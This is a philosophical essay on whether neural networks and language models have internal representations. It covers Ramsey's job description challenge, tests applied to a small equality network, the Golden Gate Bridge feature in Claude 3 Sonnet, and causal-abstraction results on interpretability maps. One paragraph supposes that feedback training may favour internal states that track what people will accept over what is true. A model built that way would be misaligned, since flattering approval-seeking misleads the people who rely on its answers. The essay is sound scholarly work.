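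Richmond's view of how to choose a content is close to Egan's. He grants that structures from many domains can model any given system, and that his account would be hopeless as a definition of representation, since everyone's hippocampus would then represent everyone else's. But he doesn't think the choice is arbitrary. For example, the activity of cells in a rat's or mouse's hippocampus varies both with where the animal is and with which way it intends to turn. Experimenters found that the correlation with intended turns arose only because the animals moved to one side when preparing to turn, which is a reason to model the cells by location.

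Richmond differs from Egan mainly in what he thinks talk of content is for. She thinks it helps to present a theory, while he thinks it helps scientists to find and test one. Critics of deflationary views like hers argue that if being a representation is a trivial status, the view amounts to denying that there are representations, and if it is a substantial one, the view is ordinary realism. Richmond avoids this objection because he doesn't say what the status is, but this also leaves him with no answer for someone who wants to know whether units 3 and 4 really are about faces. He posits no extra part, and leaves it open whether there is a representation relation or an abstract property of being a representation.

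Fictionalists hold that representations are useful fictions, as Ramstead and colleagues describe the view. They accept none of the three further entities, and for them the representation relation exists only within the fiction. A scientist can say that the units represent matching faces and make correct predictions without believing that this is literally true, much as people say that the sun goes down. The philosopher Mark Sprevak has discussed this option. One motive for it is that no attempt to explain content in natural terms has won general acceptance, yet cognitive science would lose some of its most powerful tools if it abandoned the notion of content.

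Ramstead and colleagues also report an argument against realism. If researchers can determine a state's content only by looking at what the system does, then what the system does is the real explanation, and the content is superfluous. This does not follow, because we can find out that a key fits a lock only by examining both, yet the fit is real. At most, the argument shows that content consists in other facts about the system and its surroundings, which Shea himself says.

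Ramstead and colleagues finish closer to realism than they started. They work with the free-energy principle, the theory that living systems keep reducing their uncertainty about their surroundings. They argue that even a purely mathematical account of such a system's internal states assigns those states content about the world. Their argument gives readers who do not accept the theory little reason to agree.

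### Externalism and language models

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, apply a theory of meaning to AI. In their example, an imaginary program, SmartCredit, gives a woman named Lucie a credit score of 550, so her bank refuses her a mortgage. Lucie asks what makes the number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank can show her the program's ten layers of 128 neurons and every calculation, but none of this answers her question. With other training data, the same initial program could have assessed political affiliation instead.

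Cappelen and Dever are externalists, who hold that content depends on facts outside the system. On Saul Kripke's version of externalism, a name refers to a person because a causal chain links its present use to an original naming. Cappelen and Dever start from the idea that SmartCredit's outputs are about credit risk because of their causal history. Its programmers trained it on millions of old cases and the scores human assessors had given them. But they also argue that existing externalist theories are too closely tailored to humans and must be adapted to fit AI. On their view, content involves a relation between the system and the world, not an extra part of the system.

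The case is clearer for the output than for the states in between. Lucie also points to a neuron in the middle of the network and asks what its value, 13,483, indicates about her. The bank replies that it means nothing by itself. Training compared the output with credit scores but never compared the neuron's value with anything, so this kind of history does not tie the neuron to a particular fact about Lucie. On Shea's account, the neuron might have content if later layers exploit a correlation between its value and, for example, late payments.

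Several philosophers make a similar externalist argument about language models, according to Millière and Buckner's survey. They hold that a model's words refer to things because the model got them from people whose words already referred to those things. On one version, the model is a cultural technology and its texts have meaning only derivatively, roughly as a photocopy does. This argument attributes content to the words a model produces, but again does not address its internal states.

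In "The Vector Grounding Problem", first released in April 2023, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière make the stronger claim that a language model's internal states can be about the world in their own right. Millière and Buckner explain the argument by the stages of training. Learning to predict the next word favours internal states that track facts about language, such as whether a noun is singular, but it doesn't obviously favour states whose function is to track the world. Developers then train the models further on people's judgements of their answers, which favours states that contribute to factually accurate answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this can give those states the function of carrying information about the world.

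If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right, a model can have states about the world without a camera or a body, and adding a camera would not be enough on its own. People's judgements shape these states, much as breeders shape a sheepdog's instincts, but the content of the states does not depend on how anyone later interprets them. Like Shea, they accept a real relation between internal states and the world, grounded in history, without adding an extra part to the network.

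The argument assumes that this training rewards accuracy, but people can reward only what seems accurate to them. Whenever their judgements are right, the training equally favours a state that tracks whether a claim is true and one that tracks whether people will accept it, so the disjunction problem returns. Researchers could look for cases where people judged wrongly and check whether the state follows the truth or their judgements. If it follows their judgements, it may have the function of tracking the truth and be failing at it, or it may be doing what the training selected it to do.

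## Philosophical argument: what separates a representation from a causal step

A theory of content explains what a representation is about, but it need not explain why a state is a representation. The philosopher William Ramsey drew attention to this gap in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007). He challenged anyone who finds representations in a brain or a machine to say what a state has to do there to serve as one. He calls this the job description challenge.

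### The firing pin

Ramsey's main target is the receptor notion, on which an internal state represents a condition if the condition reliably activates it. His counterexample, which Tonneau (2011) recounts in *Metaphor and Truth*, is the firing pin of a gun. The pin responds reliably to the trigger and passes the effect on by striking the cartridge, and gunsmiths put it there for that purpose, but it doesn't represent anything. Ramsey says that receptors are only "causal mediators" or "relay switches" (quoted in Ward, 2026, *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*).

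Some philosophers try to defend the receptor notion by adding that responding to the condition must be the state's function. But gunsmiths design the firing pin to respond to the trigger, so it has such a function and still isn't a representation. Shea's account also appeals to function, so it needs some reason to deny that a gun exploits the relation between pin and trigger.

Ramsey thinks this is more than a matter of words. A biologist who calls a structure a pump when all it does is absorb a chemical has made a mistake, because the structure is more like a sponge.

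Ramsey does accept that some internal states represent. His clearest case is an internal model that a system uses in place of the real thing, as a rat might use an internal map to find its way through a maze. Another case is the intermediate results of a calculation. Someone who multiplies 23 by 57 to get 1311 takes all three numerals to stand for numbers, so it is natural to treat the intermediate sums the same way. Units 3 and 4 of the equality network would qualify for a similar reason, since they hold the result of one of the comparisons behind the final answer. But Ramsey later doubts that such intermediate results really play a representational role.

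Some critics think his standard is too strict. Rupert (2018), in *Representation and mental representation*, holds that a detector can be a genuine representation if it is part of a cognitive system, which a gun is not. *Representation Re-construed* similarly proposes that scientists ascribe representations of this kind only to systems they construe as organisms. For an artificial network, the first view requires us to know whether the network is a cognitive system, and the second makes the answer depend on how people construe it. Klein and Clutton (2021), in *What Is the Job of the Job Description Challenge?*, expect only local answers, not a general one, and think that some cases meet the challenge.

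Tonneau thinks Ramsey should have gone further and rejected internal representations altogether, because nobody inside a brain reads its states the way a person reads a map. Driftwood that happens to lie in the shape of a map represents nothing until someone uses it to find the way.

### Harding's tests on the equality network

Jacqueline Harding, who later wrote about the equality network with Geiger and Icard, proposed three tests for representation in *Operationalizing representation in natural language processing* (2023). A pattern of activations represents a property in a given task only if the pattern carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform the task, and the pattern could misrepresent the property. Geiger and colleagues apply these tests to the logic circuit that the equality network implements and extend the result to units 3 and 4.

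The units pass the information test, because for inputs of 0 and 1 their values leave no doubt about whether the faces match.

They also pass the test for use. On the input (1, 1, 1, 0), setting both units to zero changes the network's answer from "different" to "same", which is the answer it would have given if the faces had matched. We would expect this change if the units had their supposed content. The order of the faces fails this test because the next layer's output does not depend on it.

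The same intervention seems to show that the units can misrepresent, because it puts them in the state for matching faces when the faces differ.

It is less clear that the tests exclude the firing pin. The pin's movement carries information about the trigger, and the gun will not fire if someone blocks the pin. If someone drops an old gun, the pin may strike even though nobody has pulled the trigger. Most people would call this a malfunction rather than say the pin was wrong about the trigger. But it has the same structure as the intervention on the network. In both cases, an internal part is in the state that normally follows a certain condition, even though the condition is absent. The misrepresentation test can separate the two cases only if we already have a reason to treat one as a mistake about something.

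Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, drops this test and proposes four conditions that are together sufficient for an internal state to represent something: the state carries information about that thing, the system can exploit the information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the thing, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Behaviour is robust if small changes in circumstances do not disrupt it.

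He objects that behaviour can fail when a representation is accurate and succeed when it is wrong. A driver who holds an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost. Another driver, whose map is wrong about everything except the highways, will do well by keeping to them. These examples count against explaining failure by misrepresentation alone. They do not show that a representation could be incapable of error, since the second map is wrong about most of the city.

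Without the test, it is also harder to deny that a gun's firing pin is a representation. Its movement carries information about the trigger and helps cause the shot, and this holds in rain, heat and darkness. Yetman could reply that he also requires the system to use the information in a way that is relevant to its content. But it is hard to explain what that means for a gun or a network without saying which uses would be correct.

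### A network that almost fits

Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that misrepresentation is the hardest test for a trained network, which is unlikely to match any simple circuit perfectly. They imagine a network that deviates from the circuit for one pair of inputs. Changing a single weight of the equality network produces such a deviation.

In the original network, h₄ is ReLU(x₄ − x₃). Suppose the weight on x₄ is 0 instead of 1. Then h₄ is ReLU(−x₃), which is always 0 because x₃ is either 0 or 1. This changes h₄ for only one of the four pairs of faces, a frowning face followed by a smiling one. Units 3 and 4 are now both 0 for that pair, as they are when the faces match, so the network gives the wrong answer for the four inputs that contain it. The network still gives the right answer for the other twelve.

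The natural description is that the network compares the shapes, compares the faces, and then compares the two results, but misrepresents one pair of faces as matching. Another description is that it compares the shapes, checks whether a smiling face precedes a frowning one, and combines the two results. This second description fits all sixteen outputs, and under it units 3 and 4 are never wrong, because they register what they are supposed to. As with the input (200, 0, 1, 0), anyone who calls this an error has to prefer the description that fits less well.

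Geiger and colleagues suggest that the circuit with the error may be simpler. It uses the same operation, a test for sameness, three times, whereas its rival needs two different operations. But the check for "smiling, then frowning" is simple too, and an engineer might find it easier to build than a test for sameness. When only one weight is altered, simplicity is hardly enough to decide between the two circuits. It would matter more in a large network with thousands of scattered deviations, where the exact description might be too long for anyone to use.

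A better reason would be that the network sits inside a larger system that treats its wrong answers as errors and adjusts it accordingly. The circuit that compares faces is then an ideal towards which the network moves. This is a fact about the system that doesn't depend on anyone's preference for simple descriptions. As with Swampman, though, two networks with identical weights could then differ in whether they misrepresent anything.

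The less accurate description may also predict more. Researchers see only a sample of what a system does, and they want to know how it will behave on new inputs or after more training. Geiger and colleagues imagine a child who passes the test with shapes and faces. If she has learned to compare relations in general, she should also pass when arrows replace the faces. If she fails, they would conclude that her internal state represents sameness only within a limited domain, if at all. Researchers could test the altered network in a similar way. The exact description will always be more accurate on the original sixteen inputs, but the other might better predict what happens after further training.

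This kind of success can be tested, so the choice of description isn't arbitrary. But the choice depends on what researchers want to predict, and Geiger and colleagues conclude that claims about representation are closely connected to the aims of explanation. Researchers have a reason to speak of errors when doing so helps them predict what the network does, but they would have a reason to think the errors belong to the network itself if it corrected them.

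Poldrack (2020), in *The physics of representation*, uses a network's training objective to judge when its representations are wrong. Researchers can alter a picture of a panda so slightly that people notice no change, yet an image network labels it a gibbon. This is another disjunction problem, since the network's internal "gibbon" state might stand for gibbons or suitably altered pandas. Poldrack rejects that reading because we know the network was trained to reduce errors in labelling objects, and by that objective "gibbon" is the wrong label for a panda.

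This works well for the label but, as with SmartCredit, less well for the states in between, which the training objective does not score. When the altered equality network gives a wrong answer, we can say either that units 3 and 4 misrepresent the faces, or that they correctly register whether a smiling face precedes a frowning one and the rest of the network wrongly treats this as a test for sameness. The objective does not determine which state is mistaken.

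### Evidence for a representation and evidence for a relay

Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Desiderata of evidence for representation in neuroscience*, set out what neuroscientists look for when they claim that a neural response represents a feature, by which they mean a property of the world. They identify four kinds of evidence:

- Sensitivity: the response reveals much about the feature.
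- Specificity: most of the variation in the response is due to the feature.
- Invariance: the response depends on the feature in the same way when other features change.
- Functionality: the response makes the information available to later processes, for example by causing behaviour.

Their example is a brain response to ripe apples. If all the ripe apples in an experiment are red and all the unripe ones green, a response to colour will look like a response to ripeness. Adding apples that stay green when ripe shows which of the two the brain is responding to.

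The first two kinds of evidence, sensitivity and specificity, can be calculated from the feature s and the response r. The entropy H measures how uncertain a variable is, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. The mutual information I(s; r) is H(s) − H(s|r), the amount by which knowing r reduces the uncertainty about s. Sensitivity is I(s; r)/H(s) and specificity is I(s; r)/H(r), so both range from 0 to 1.

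Suppose the four pairs of faces are equally frequent in the equality network. Whether the faces match then has an entropy of 1 bit. The joint state of units 3 and 4 is (0, 0) half the time, (1, 0) a quarter of the time and (0, 1) a quarter of the time, so its entropy is 1.5 bits. Since the state always determines whether the faces match, the mutual information is 1 bit. The sensitivity is therefore 1 and the specificity is 1/1.5, or about 0.67. The specificity is below 1 because the units also carry the order of the faces, which the network does not use. The sum h₃ + h₄ omits the order and scores 1 on both measures.

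| Network | Internal state | Supposed content | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | h₃ and h₄ | whether the faces match | 1 | 0.67 |
| original | h₃ + h₄ | whether the faces match | 1 | 1 |
| altered | h₃ and h₄ | whether the faces match | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| altered | h₃ and h₄ | whether a smiling face precedes a frowning one | 1 | 1 |

In the altered network, the best-fitting content on both measures is the one on which the units make no mistake. Pohl and colleagues allow for inaccurate representations. Someone who is bad at recognising trees will often mistake other trees for beeches, but being a beech may still be the property to which their internal state is most sensitive. The altered units, however, are not most sensitive to the property they would be getting wrong, so any claim that they misrepresent the faces needs support from something other than these two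 measures.

According to Sprevak and Fallon's summary, Ramsey and the neuroscientist John Krakauer have replied that Pohl and colleagues overstate what researchers gain by positing representations, because a researcher who speaks only of causal mediators can explain and predict just as much. The firing pin example supports their argument because a firing pin would do well on all four kinds of evidence. In a working gun, its movement is sensitive and specific to the pull of the trigger, doesn't depend on who pulls it, and causes the shot.

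Pohl and colleagues aimed to describe what neuroscientists already treat as evidence of representation, not to define representation. A doctor can likewise treat a fever as evidence of malaria while knowing that other illnesses cause fevers. But a fever does little to help the doctor tell malaria from flu, and the four kinds of evidence have the same limit when a neuroscientist is trying to tell a representation from a relay. They are much better at showing which property a state responds to, once we have decided to call that state a representation.

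Krakauer and Ramsey want a higher standard, which could depend on how higher-level operations use the state. The equality network does little to meet such a standard, because its next layer only adds and subtracts h₃ and h₄ with fixed weights. The case for representation would be stronger in a system that could store the result of comparing the faces, return to it later and apply it to a different problem.

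Kenneth Aizawa objects that evidence for representations need not consist of covariation. Scientists also posit unmeasured states to explain what they observe. This is a reasonable way to study a brain, which researchers can record only in part. In the equality network, every state has already been recorded, so inferring that a state exists between the faces and the answer does not settle whether that state represents anything.

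Talk of mediators may still be less useful than talk of representation for picking out one cause among several. When a neuroscientist says that a brain cell represents an edge, the edge is only one of the causes of the cell's activity. *Evaluating Neural Representations* (2024) argues that without talk of representation, neuroscientists would lack a convenient way to justify focusing on that distant cause and ignoring the steps in between. They might therefore want to keep the word "represents" even if Ramsey is right about relays. But a researcher can also just say that the edge is the cause of interest, and a convenient way of picking out one cause is close to what Egan means by a gloss.

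### States that direct action

Most of this debate is about states that register how things are, but Ward asks when a state that shapes a system's behaviour counts as a representation, such as a command or a goal. She calls the counterpart of a receptor a trigger, meaning a state that reliably brings about a specific behaviour. For example, when a nerve cell in the spinal cord fires, a muscle contracts, but the firing does not represent the command to contract.

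Ward's condition for representation is that a state can bring about the same outcome through different behaviours. A state of the premotor cortex, a brain area involved in planning movement, can lead a monkey to grasp an object with different fingers or from different starting positions, as the situation requires. Saying that the state represents grasping helps explain why the outcome stays the same although the movements vary. If the state always produced the same movement, Ward says, a simple causal explanation would be enough.

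The state must also make a specific contribution, so that small changes in it lead to small changes in the outcome. Parts of the brain that keep the body balanced are necessary for throwing a ball, but they do not represent throwing, because they contribute equally to many other actions.

Units 3 and 4 of the equality network do not seem to meet this condition. When both are 0, the answer is "same" if the shapes match and "different" if they don't, so the same state leads to different behaviours. But the state doesn't bring about any particular outcome through those behaviours. If we count a correct answer as the outcome, then every working unit in the network contributes to it, much as balance contributes to throwing. This doesn't count against the claim that the units register whether the faces match, since Ward takes no side in the dispute about receptors.

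One difficulty for Ward's account is that it depends on how finely we divide behaviour. The same nerve signal moves an arm differently when the hand is holding a brick. If the movements with and without the brick count as two behaviours with one outcome, the nerve cell begins to look like the premotor cortex. Ward accepts that behaviours and outcomes come at many levels of detail. Her account needs this flexibility to cover both single neurons and a person's intention to buy a train ticket, but the flexibility leaves room for disagreement about particular cases.

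### The case that artificial networks pass

Poldrack thinks that image networks meet Ramsey's challenge. He agrees that responding reliably to something is not enough to represent it. Cells in the pancreas respond reliably to blood sugar, but few philosophers would say they represent it in the way brains represent things. His argument is mainly about the structure of the networks. Early layers respond to simple things such as edges, and later layers respond to more complex things such as dog faces. He thinks this structure reflects how the visible world is built up from parts.

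He supports this with comparisons between networks and monkey brains. Researchers trained networks to label objects in images, without using brain data, and then used the networks' activations to predict the activity of neurons in monkeys. Early layers best predicted activity in early visual areas, and later layers best predicted activity in later ones. Another team used a network to design pictures that made individual monkey neurons fire far more strongly than any available natural picture.

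These results show that the two systems have a good deal in common, but not that what they share is representation. If the monkey's neurons are relays, the resemblance suggests that the network's units are relays too. Poldrack also cites experiments in which stimulating the brains of mice made them behave as if they had seen something that wasn't there. He takes this to show that a state can have its usual effects when the thing it represents is absent. But setting a unit of the equality network to zero or moving a firing pin by hand has the same kind of effect.

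His most general argument is that any system that behaves intelligently must have representations. One photograph of his cat has about 1.5 million pixels, each with 256 possible shades of grey. No system could store the right response to every possible picture of that size, so it has to rely on some structure in the world.

Yetman makes a similar argument about language models. Critics sometimes suggest that these models only retrieve memorised patterns, as if from a huge table of inputs and outputs. A multiplication table that ends at 12 × 12 does not contain the answer to 13 × 12, so Yetman looks for cases where models succeed on inputs that were not in their training data.

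One of his cases is Othello-GPT, a network that Li and colleagues (2023) trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, with no information about the board or the rules. At its best, the network continued a game with a legal move 99.99% of the time. When the researchers retrained it on data that left out a quarter of the possible courses of play, it still made legal moves 99.98% of the time in ordinary games, so memorisation can hardly explain its performance.

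In the other case, Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave a language model sixty examples of numerical colour codes with their names, all from one part of the spectrum, and asked it to name colours from another part. The correct name was among the model's three likeliest answers 34% of the time. They then reassigned the codes while preserving the relations between the colours, so that the individual pairs were unlikely to be in the training data. The figure was 36% with these codes, but 13% when the codes were assigned at random. This suggests the model relied on how the colours are related and had not simply memorised the pairs.

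Both studies are good evidence against a simple lookup table. Yetman then treats representations as the only serious alternative, but Ramsey's relays are another. The equality network computes each of its sixteen answers by comparing and combining its inputs rather than looking the answer up in a table, but the dispute is about whether its hidden units are more than relays. Yetman recognizes that success on new inputs does not by itself prove that a model uses representations, and he turns to experiments on internal states for more direct evidence.

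Yetman also considers a more flexible table that groups similar inputs. A translation program might store fragments of "kitten" and, because "kitty" shares several of them, translate both words into French as *chaton*. He says that the stored groups are representations of the input. If so, his conclusion is easier to reach but weaker, because a group that responds to certain letter pairs is much like a receptor.

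*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) starts with an internal state of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found a direction in the model that became active when a text mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge. It also responded to descriptions of the bridge in different languages and to pictures of it. Its strongest responses occurred only when the bridge was present, though related things, such as other San Francisco landmarks, could activate it weakly. When the researchers forced it to ten times its normal maximum, the model kept returning to the bridge in conversation and claimed to be the bridge when asked about its physical form.

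Beckmann and Queloz recognize that correlation with the bridge is not enough, and they cite Yetman's requirement that the state play a causal role. They conclude that the direction is a functional analogue of a human concept. To account for the possibility of error, they rely on Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument that training gives internal states functions by selecting them for what they do.

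Krakauer and Ramsey could accept the experiment's findings and still say that the direction mediates between mentions of the bridge and talk about the bridge. The intervention also pushed the direction well beyond its normal range, so it is weaker evidence of what the direction does in ordinary use. But the case for calling the direction a representation is still stronger than the case for the firing pin. Many different inputs activate the direction, and its effect can be a claim about the model's body in one conversation and a change of subject in another. If talking about the bridge counts as an outcome, the direction seems to meet Ward's condition better than anything in the equality network does. That would make it a state that directs the model to talk about the bridge, but would not settle whether it also registers that the bridge is under discussion.

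*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) adopts Harding's tests but goes further, describing features, meaning the variables that matter in a network's computation, as unseen entities that researchers must posit and discover, like subatomic particles. The comparison is right that nobody can tell which variables matter by looking at a list of weights. But physicists posited particles as further constituents of matter, whereas if the Golden Gate direction passed Harding's tests, it would have a role in the network without being an additional part of it.

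## Formal results: when a network carries out a described computation

The claim that units 3 and 4 of the equality network represent a match depends on the claim that the network compares the shapes, compares the faces and then compares the two results. Geiger and colleagues derive the content of the units from the units' place in that computation. If another computation described the network just as well, the units might have a different content, or none. We therefore need to know what makes it true that a network carries out one computation rather than another.

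### How a stone could run a program

In 1967, the philosopher Hilary Putnam proposed that a physical system runs a program if we can match its states with the program's states so that every step of the program has a matching step in the system.

If a system runs a program whenever its physical states can be matched in order to the program's states, the test is too easy to pass. Suppose a program takes a traffic light from red to green to amber and back to red, and a stone lying in the sun warms from 10 to 13 degrees. If we match 10 degrees with red, 11 with green, 12 with amber and 13 with red again, the stone counts as running the program. We can match a longer program by dividing the temperature range more finely. Philosophers call arguments of this kind triviality arguments. Hilary Putnam (in 1988) and John Searle (in 1992) published well-known versions, and Ian Hinckfuss had an earlier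 one. If almost everything runs every program, saying that a brain or a network runs one tells us very little about it.

David Chalmers replied in 1996 that a match must meet much stricter conditions. If a cloud passes and the stone cools from 12 degrees to 11, it no longer matches the program, which never goes from amber back to green. The match also treats the program's whole state as a single item, whereas Chalmers describes programs as combinatorial state automata, whose state is a list of separate values. To run such a program, a thing must have a separate part for each value, and the stone has only a single temperature. The parts must also affect one another as the values do. If the program compares two inputs, for example, changing the part for one input must change the part for the result.

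### Causal models and causal abstraction

Geiger and colleagues agree with the spirit of this reply, but want an exact account of what it means for parts to affect one another "as the values do". They use causal models. A causal model consists of variables, each with a set of possible values, and a rule for each variable that computes its value from other variables. The equality network is a causal model with thirteen variables. The following circuit is another, with four inputs A₁ to A₄ that are 0 or 1:

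- B₁ is 1 if A₁ = A₂, and 0 otherwise.
- B₂ is 1 if A₃ = A₄, and 0 otherwise.
- C is 1 if B₁ = B₂, and 0 otherwise.

C is the answer, where 1 means "same". An intervention replaces a variable's rule with a constant. For example, if B₂ is set to 1, it no longer depends on A₃ and A₄, but C still follows its own rule. In an interchange intervention, the constant is the value the variable has for another input.

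Causal abstraction is a relation between a detailed model L, such as the network, and a simpler model H, such as the circuit. It requires one map, τ, from the states of L to the states of H, and another, ω, from interventions on L to interventions on H. For every intervention i that ω covers, the maps must satisfy

τ(Run(L after i)) = Run(H after ω(i)).

In other words, intervening on the network, running it and converting the result must give the same state as converting the intervention first and then running the circuit. The simplest way to get such maps is to sort the variables of L into groups, with one group for each variable of H and possibly some left over. Geiger and colleagues call H a constructive abstraction of L if this works. For the equality network, it does:

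| Circuit variable | Network variables | The circuit variable is 1 when |
|---|---|---|
| A₁ to A₄ | x₁ to x₄ | the input is 1 |
| B₁ | h₁ and h₂ | h₁ = h₂ |
| B₂ | h₃ and h₄ | h₃ = h₄ |
| C | the output | the output is 0 |

The units g₁ to g₄ match nothing in the circuit. On the input (1, 1, 1, 0), setting h₃ and h₄ to 0 changes the network's answer from "different" to "same". According to the table, this intervention sets B₂ to 1. Since B₁ is already 1, the circuit's answer also becomes "same". The network and the circuit agree on all four combinations of B₁ and B₂.

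The agreement covers only values that some input can produce. No input of 0s and 1s makes both h₁ and h₂ equal to 1. If an experimenter forces both to 1 while the faces match, the two equal values count as a match in the table, so the circuit's answer is "same". But the network's output is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, or "different". This doesn't refute the abstraction, because the maps may leave some states out, but the abstraction guarantees nothing about what happens when someone forces the network into a state that no input can produce.

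### Translation and a second circuit

Trained networks rarely divide into such neat groups of units. Before the grouping, Geiger and colleagues therefore allow what they call a translation, which re-describes a system's variables in a way that can be undone. For example, we can replace h₃ and h₄ with their sum s and their difference d, then recover them as h₃ = (s + d)/2 and h₄ = (s − d)/2. Apart from a change of scale, this translation rotates the axes by 45 degrees.

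Intervening on the new variables can give a unit a value it never has in a normal run. On the input (1, 1, 1, 0), s and d are both 1. Setting s to 0 while keeping d at 1 makes h₃ equal to 0.5 and h₄ equal to −0.5, although ReLU prevents negative values in a normal run. The answer still changes to "same", as the circuit predicts, because the second layer depends only on the sum of h₃ and h₄. We could therefore match B₂ with s alone.

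On the definition that Geiger and colleagues propose, a system implements a computation if the computation is a constructive abstraction of some translation of the system. The definition leaves open which translations to allow, and this turns out to matter a great deal. They give a second circuit to show why:

- D₁ is 1 if A₁ = A₂, and 0 otherwise.
- D₂ is 1 if both pairs match or neither does, and 0 otherwise. It depends directly on all four inputs.
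- C is a copy of D₂.

This circuit gives the same answers as the first, but it doesn't seem to reach them by comparing the results of two comparisons. D₁ tracks whether the first pair match, but no other variable depends on it, so overwriting it never changes the answer. By Harding's tests, D₁ carries the information but the circuit does not use it. No variable holds the result of comparing the second pair.

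There is nevertheless a translation that turns the second circuit into the first. It keeps D₁ as B₁ and makes B₂ equal to 1 whenever D₁ = D₂. On the input (1, 0, 0, 1), for example, D₁ is 0 and D₂ is 1, which gives 0 for both B₁ and B₂. That is correct, because neither pair matches. The price is that simple interventions on the first circuit become complicated operations on the second. To get the effect of setting B₁ to 1, we have to set D₁ to 1 and also replace the rule for D₂ with one that compares only A₃ and A₄. (Geiger and colleagues print this as the recipe for setting B₁ to 0, but their own translation makes it the one for 1.)

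No set of states in the second circuit both has the content that the first pair match and affects the answer accordingly. The only candidate is this operation on the circuit's rules, which Geiger and colleagues are willing to count as a kind of vehicle. They suggest that, in a sense, the circuit represents the first pair as matching if performing the operation would leave its behaviour unchanged. They also recognise that many people will deny that the second circuit implements the first at all. Anyone who denies it has to rule out this translation without also ruling out the ones needed for trained networks.

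### The rotation experiment

Geiger and other colleagues showed in 2024 that trained networks do need translations. They trained a network on the same task as the equality network and looked for the three-gate circuit inside it. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) repeats the experiment and describes the method, distributed alignment search.

The researchers first decide how many coordinates of a layer to reserve for each circuit variable, and start with an arbitrary rotation of the layer's activation space. They then run the network on one input, rotate the layer's activations, replace the coordinates reserved for a variable such as B₁ with the values from another input, rotate back and let the network finish. They compare the network's answer with the circuit's answer after the matching intervention. When the two differ, the training procedure adjusts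 the rotation slightly and keeps the network's weights fixed. The final score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of new interventions for which the two answers match.

No set of single units matched the circuit's variables, but rotated coordinates did. Since a rotation can only form weighted sums of activation values, most of the comparing must happen in the network itself. The result is good evidence that the network has the circuit's causal structure, although Sutter and colleagues note that the 2024 experiments also found scores above chance in networks with random weights. The finding is about the network's operations, and it supports a claim about content only if we assume that content comes from causal role.

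### A theorem about unrestricted translations

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction limits researchers to rotations. Sutter and colleagues proved that without such a limit the notion becomes nearly empty. Their theorem applies to any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a list, even an endless one. Texts and digital images meet this condition.
- No two inputs produce the same activation at any layer.
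- At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that would lead to it.
- The network is big enough to reserve a unit for each variable of the algorithm, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

Given these conditions, every algorithm for the task that fits inside the network is an abstraction of it under some translation, so the network implements all of them. The algorithms must give the same answers as the network, so this does not mean that a network that compares faces also implements a chess program.

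To see how the proof works in a small case, suppose a layer has two units and we want to find one variable of some algorithm in it. We number the inputs and choose a translation that maps the activation for input 3 to the coordinates (3, 3), the activation for input 7 to (7, 7), and so on. The first coordinate can stand for the algorithm's variable because the input's number determines the variable's value. An interchange intervention that puts the first coordinate from input 7 into a run on input 3 gives (7, 3). No input produces this pair, so we can choose which activation it maps back to. We work out what the algorithm would output if its variable came from input 7 and everything else came from input 3, then choose an unused activation that makes the rest of the network produce that output. If we do this for every pair of numbers, the network will pass every test, whatever the algorithm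 is.

The second condition ensures that each input can have its own number, and the third ensures that a suitable activation exists. In this construction, whoever chooses the translation carries out the algorithm in advance and builds its answers into the translation. The later layers only have to be able to give each answer when they receive the right activation.

The equality network fails the second condition, because two squares and two diamonds produce the same values of h₁ and h₂. This rules out some false descriptions of the network. For example, suppose an algorithm stores a copy of x₁ and later compares the copy with x₂. Changing the stored copy to 1 should make the first pair match if x₂ is 1 and mismatch if x₂ is 0. But inputs that begin with (1, 1) and (0, 0) have the same activation in the first hidden layer if their faces are the same, so any intervention there has the same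 effect on both, whatever translation is used.

Larger networks probably have less of this protection. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, almost certainly keeps all inputs distinct when its weights are random, if we ignore rounding. They are less sure of the third condition, since some language models may be unable to produce some words in their vocabulary, but they cite evidence that this is rare in practice.

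### Learned maps on trained and untrained networks

The theorem shows that a suitable translation exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore repeated the rotation experiment with more powerful maps. Each object in their version is a list of four numbers, and the network has three layers of sixteen units. They looked for three algorithms: one that makes both comparisons and then compares the results, one that makes only the first comparison as a separate step, and one that stores a copy of the first object.

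They tried three kinds of map: groups of single units, linear maps (rotations, possibly with a reflection), and non-linear maps that a second, reversible neural network learned.

| Map | The two algorithms that make comparisons | The algorithm that copies the first object |
|---|---|---|
| single units | usually the lowest scores | about 50% |
| linear | much lower scores in the third layer than before it | about 50% |
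| non-linear | close to the maximum in all three layers | about 50% |

One might conclude from linear maps that the network holds the results of its comparisons in the first two layers but no longer in the third, but non-linear maps don't support that conclusion. The most complex map also scored above 80% on an untrained network with random weights.

Sutter and colleagues also tested language models from the Pythia family, with between 31 million and 410 million weights. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the two larger models learned the task, but with a non-linear map, the algorithm perfectly matched untrained models of every size.

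These untrained models don't meet the theorem's last condition, so the experiment goes beyond what the theorem predicts. A likely explanation is that an untrained model still preserves its input, and that the map, itself a trained network with several layers, learned to do the rest of the computation.

Geiger and colleagues say that, in these experiments, Sutter and colleagues found it strikingly difficult to identify the right interventions, and that multi-layered reversible networks could not even learn them. This fits only the algorithm that copies the first object, where the score stayed near 50%, no better than guessing. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their map was too small, since the layers still seem to contain the first object. For the other algorithms, the reversible networks learned maps that worked almost perfectly. Geiger and colleagues therefore can't use the difficulty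 of learning such maps to argue that the theorem doesn't matter in practice.

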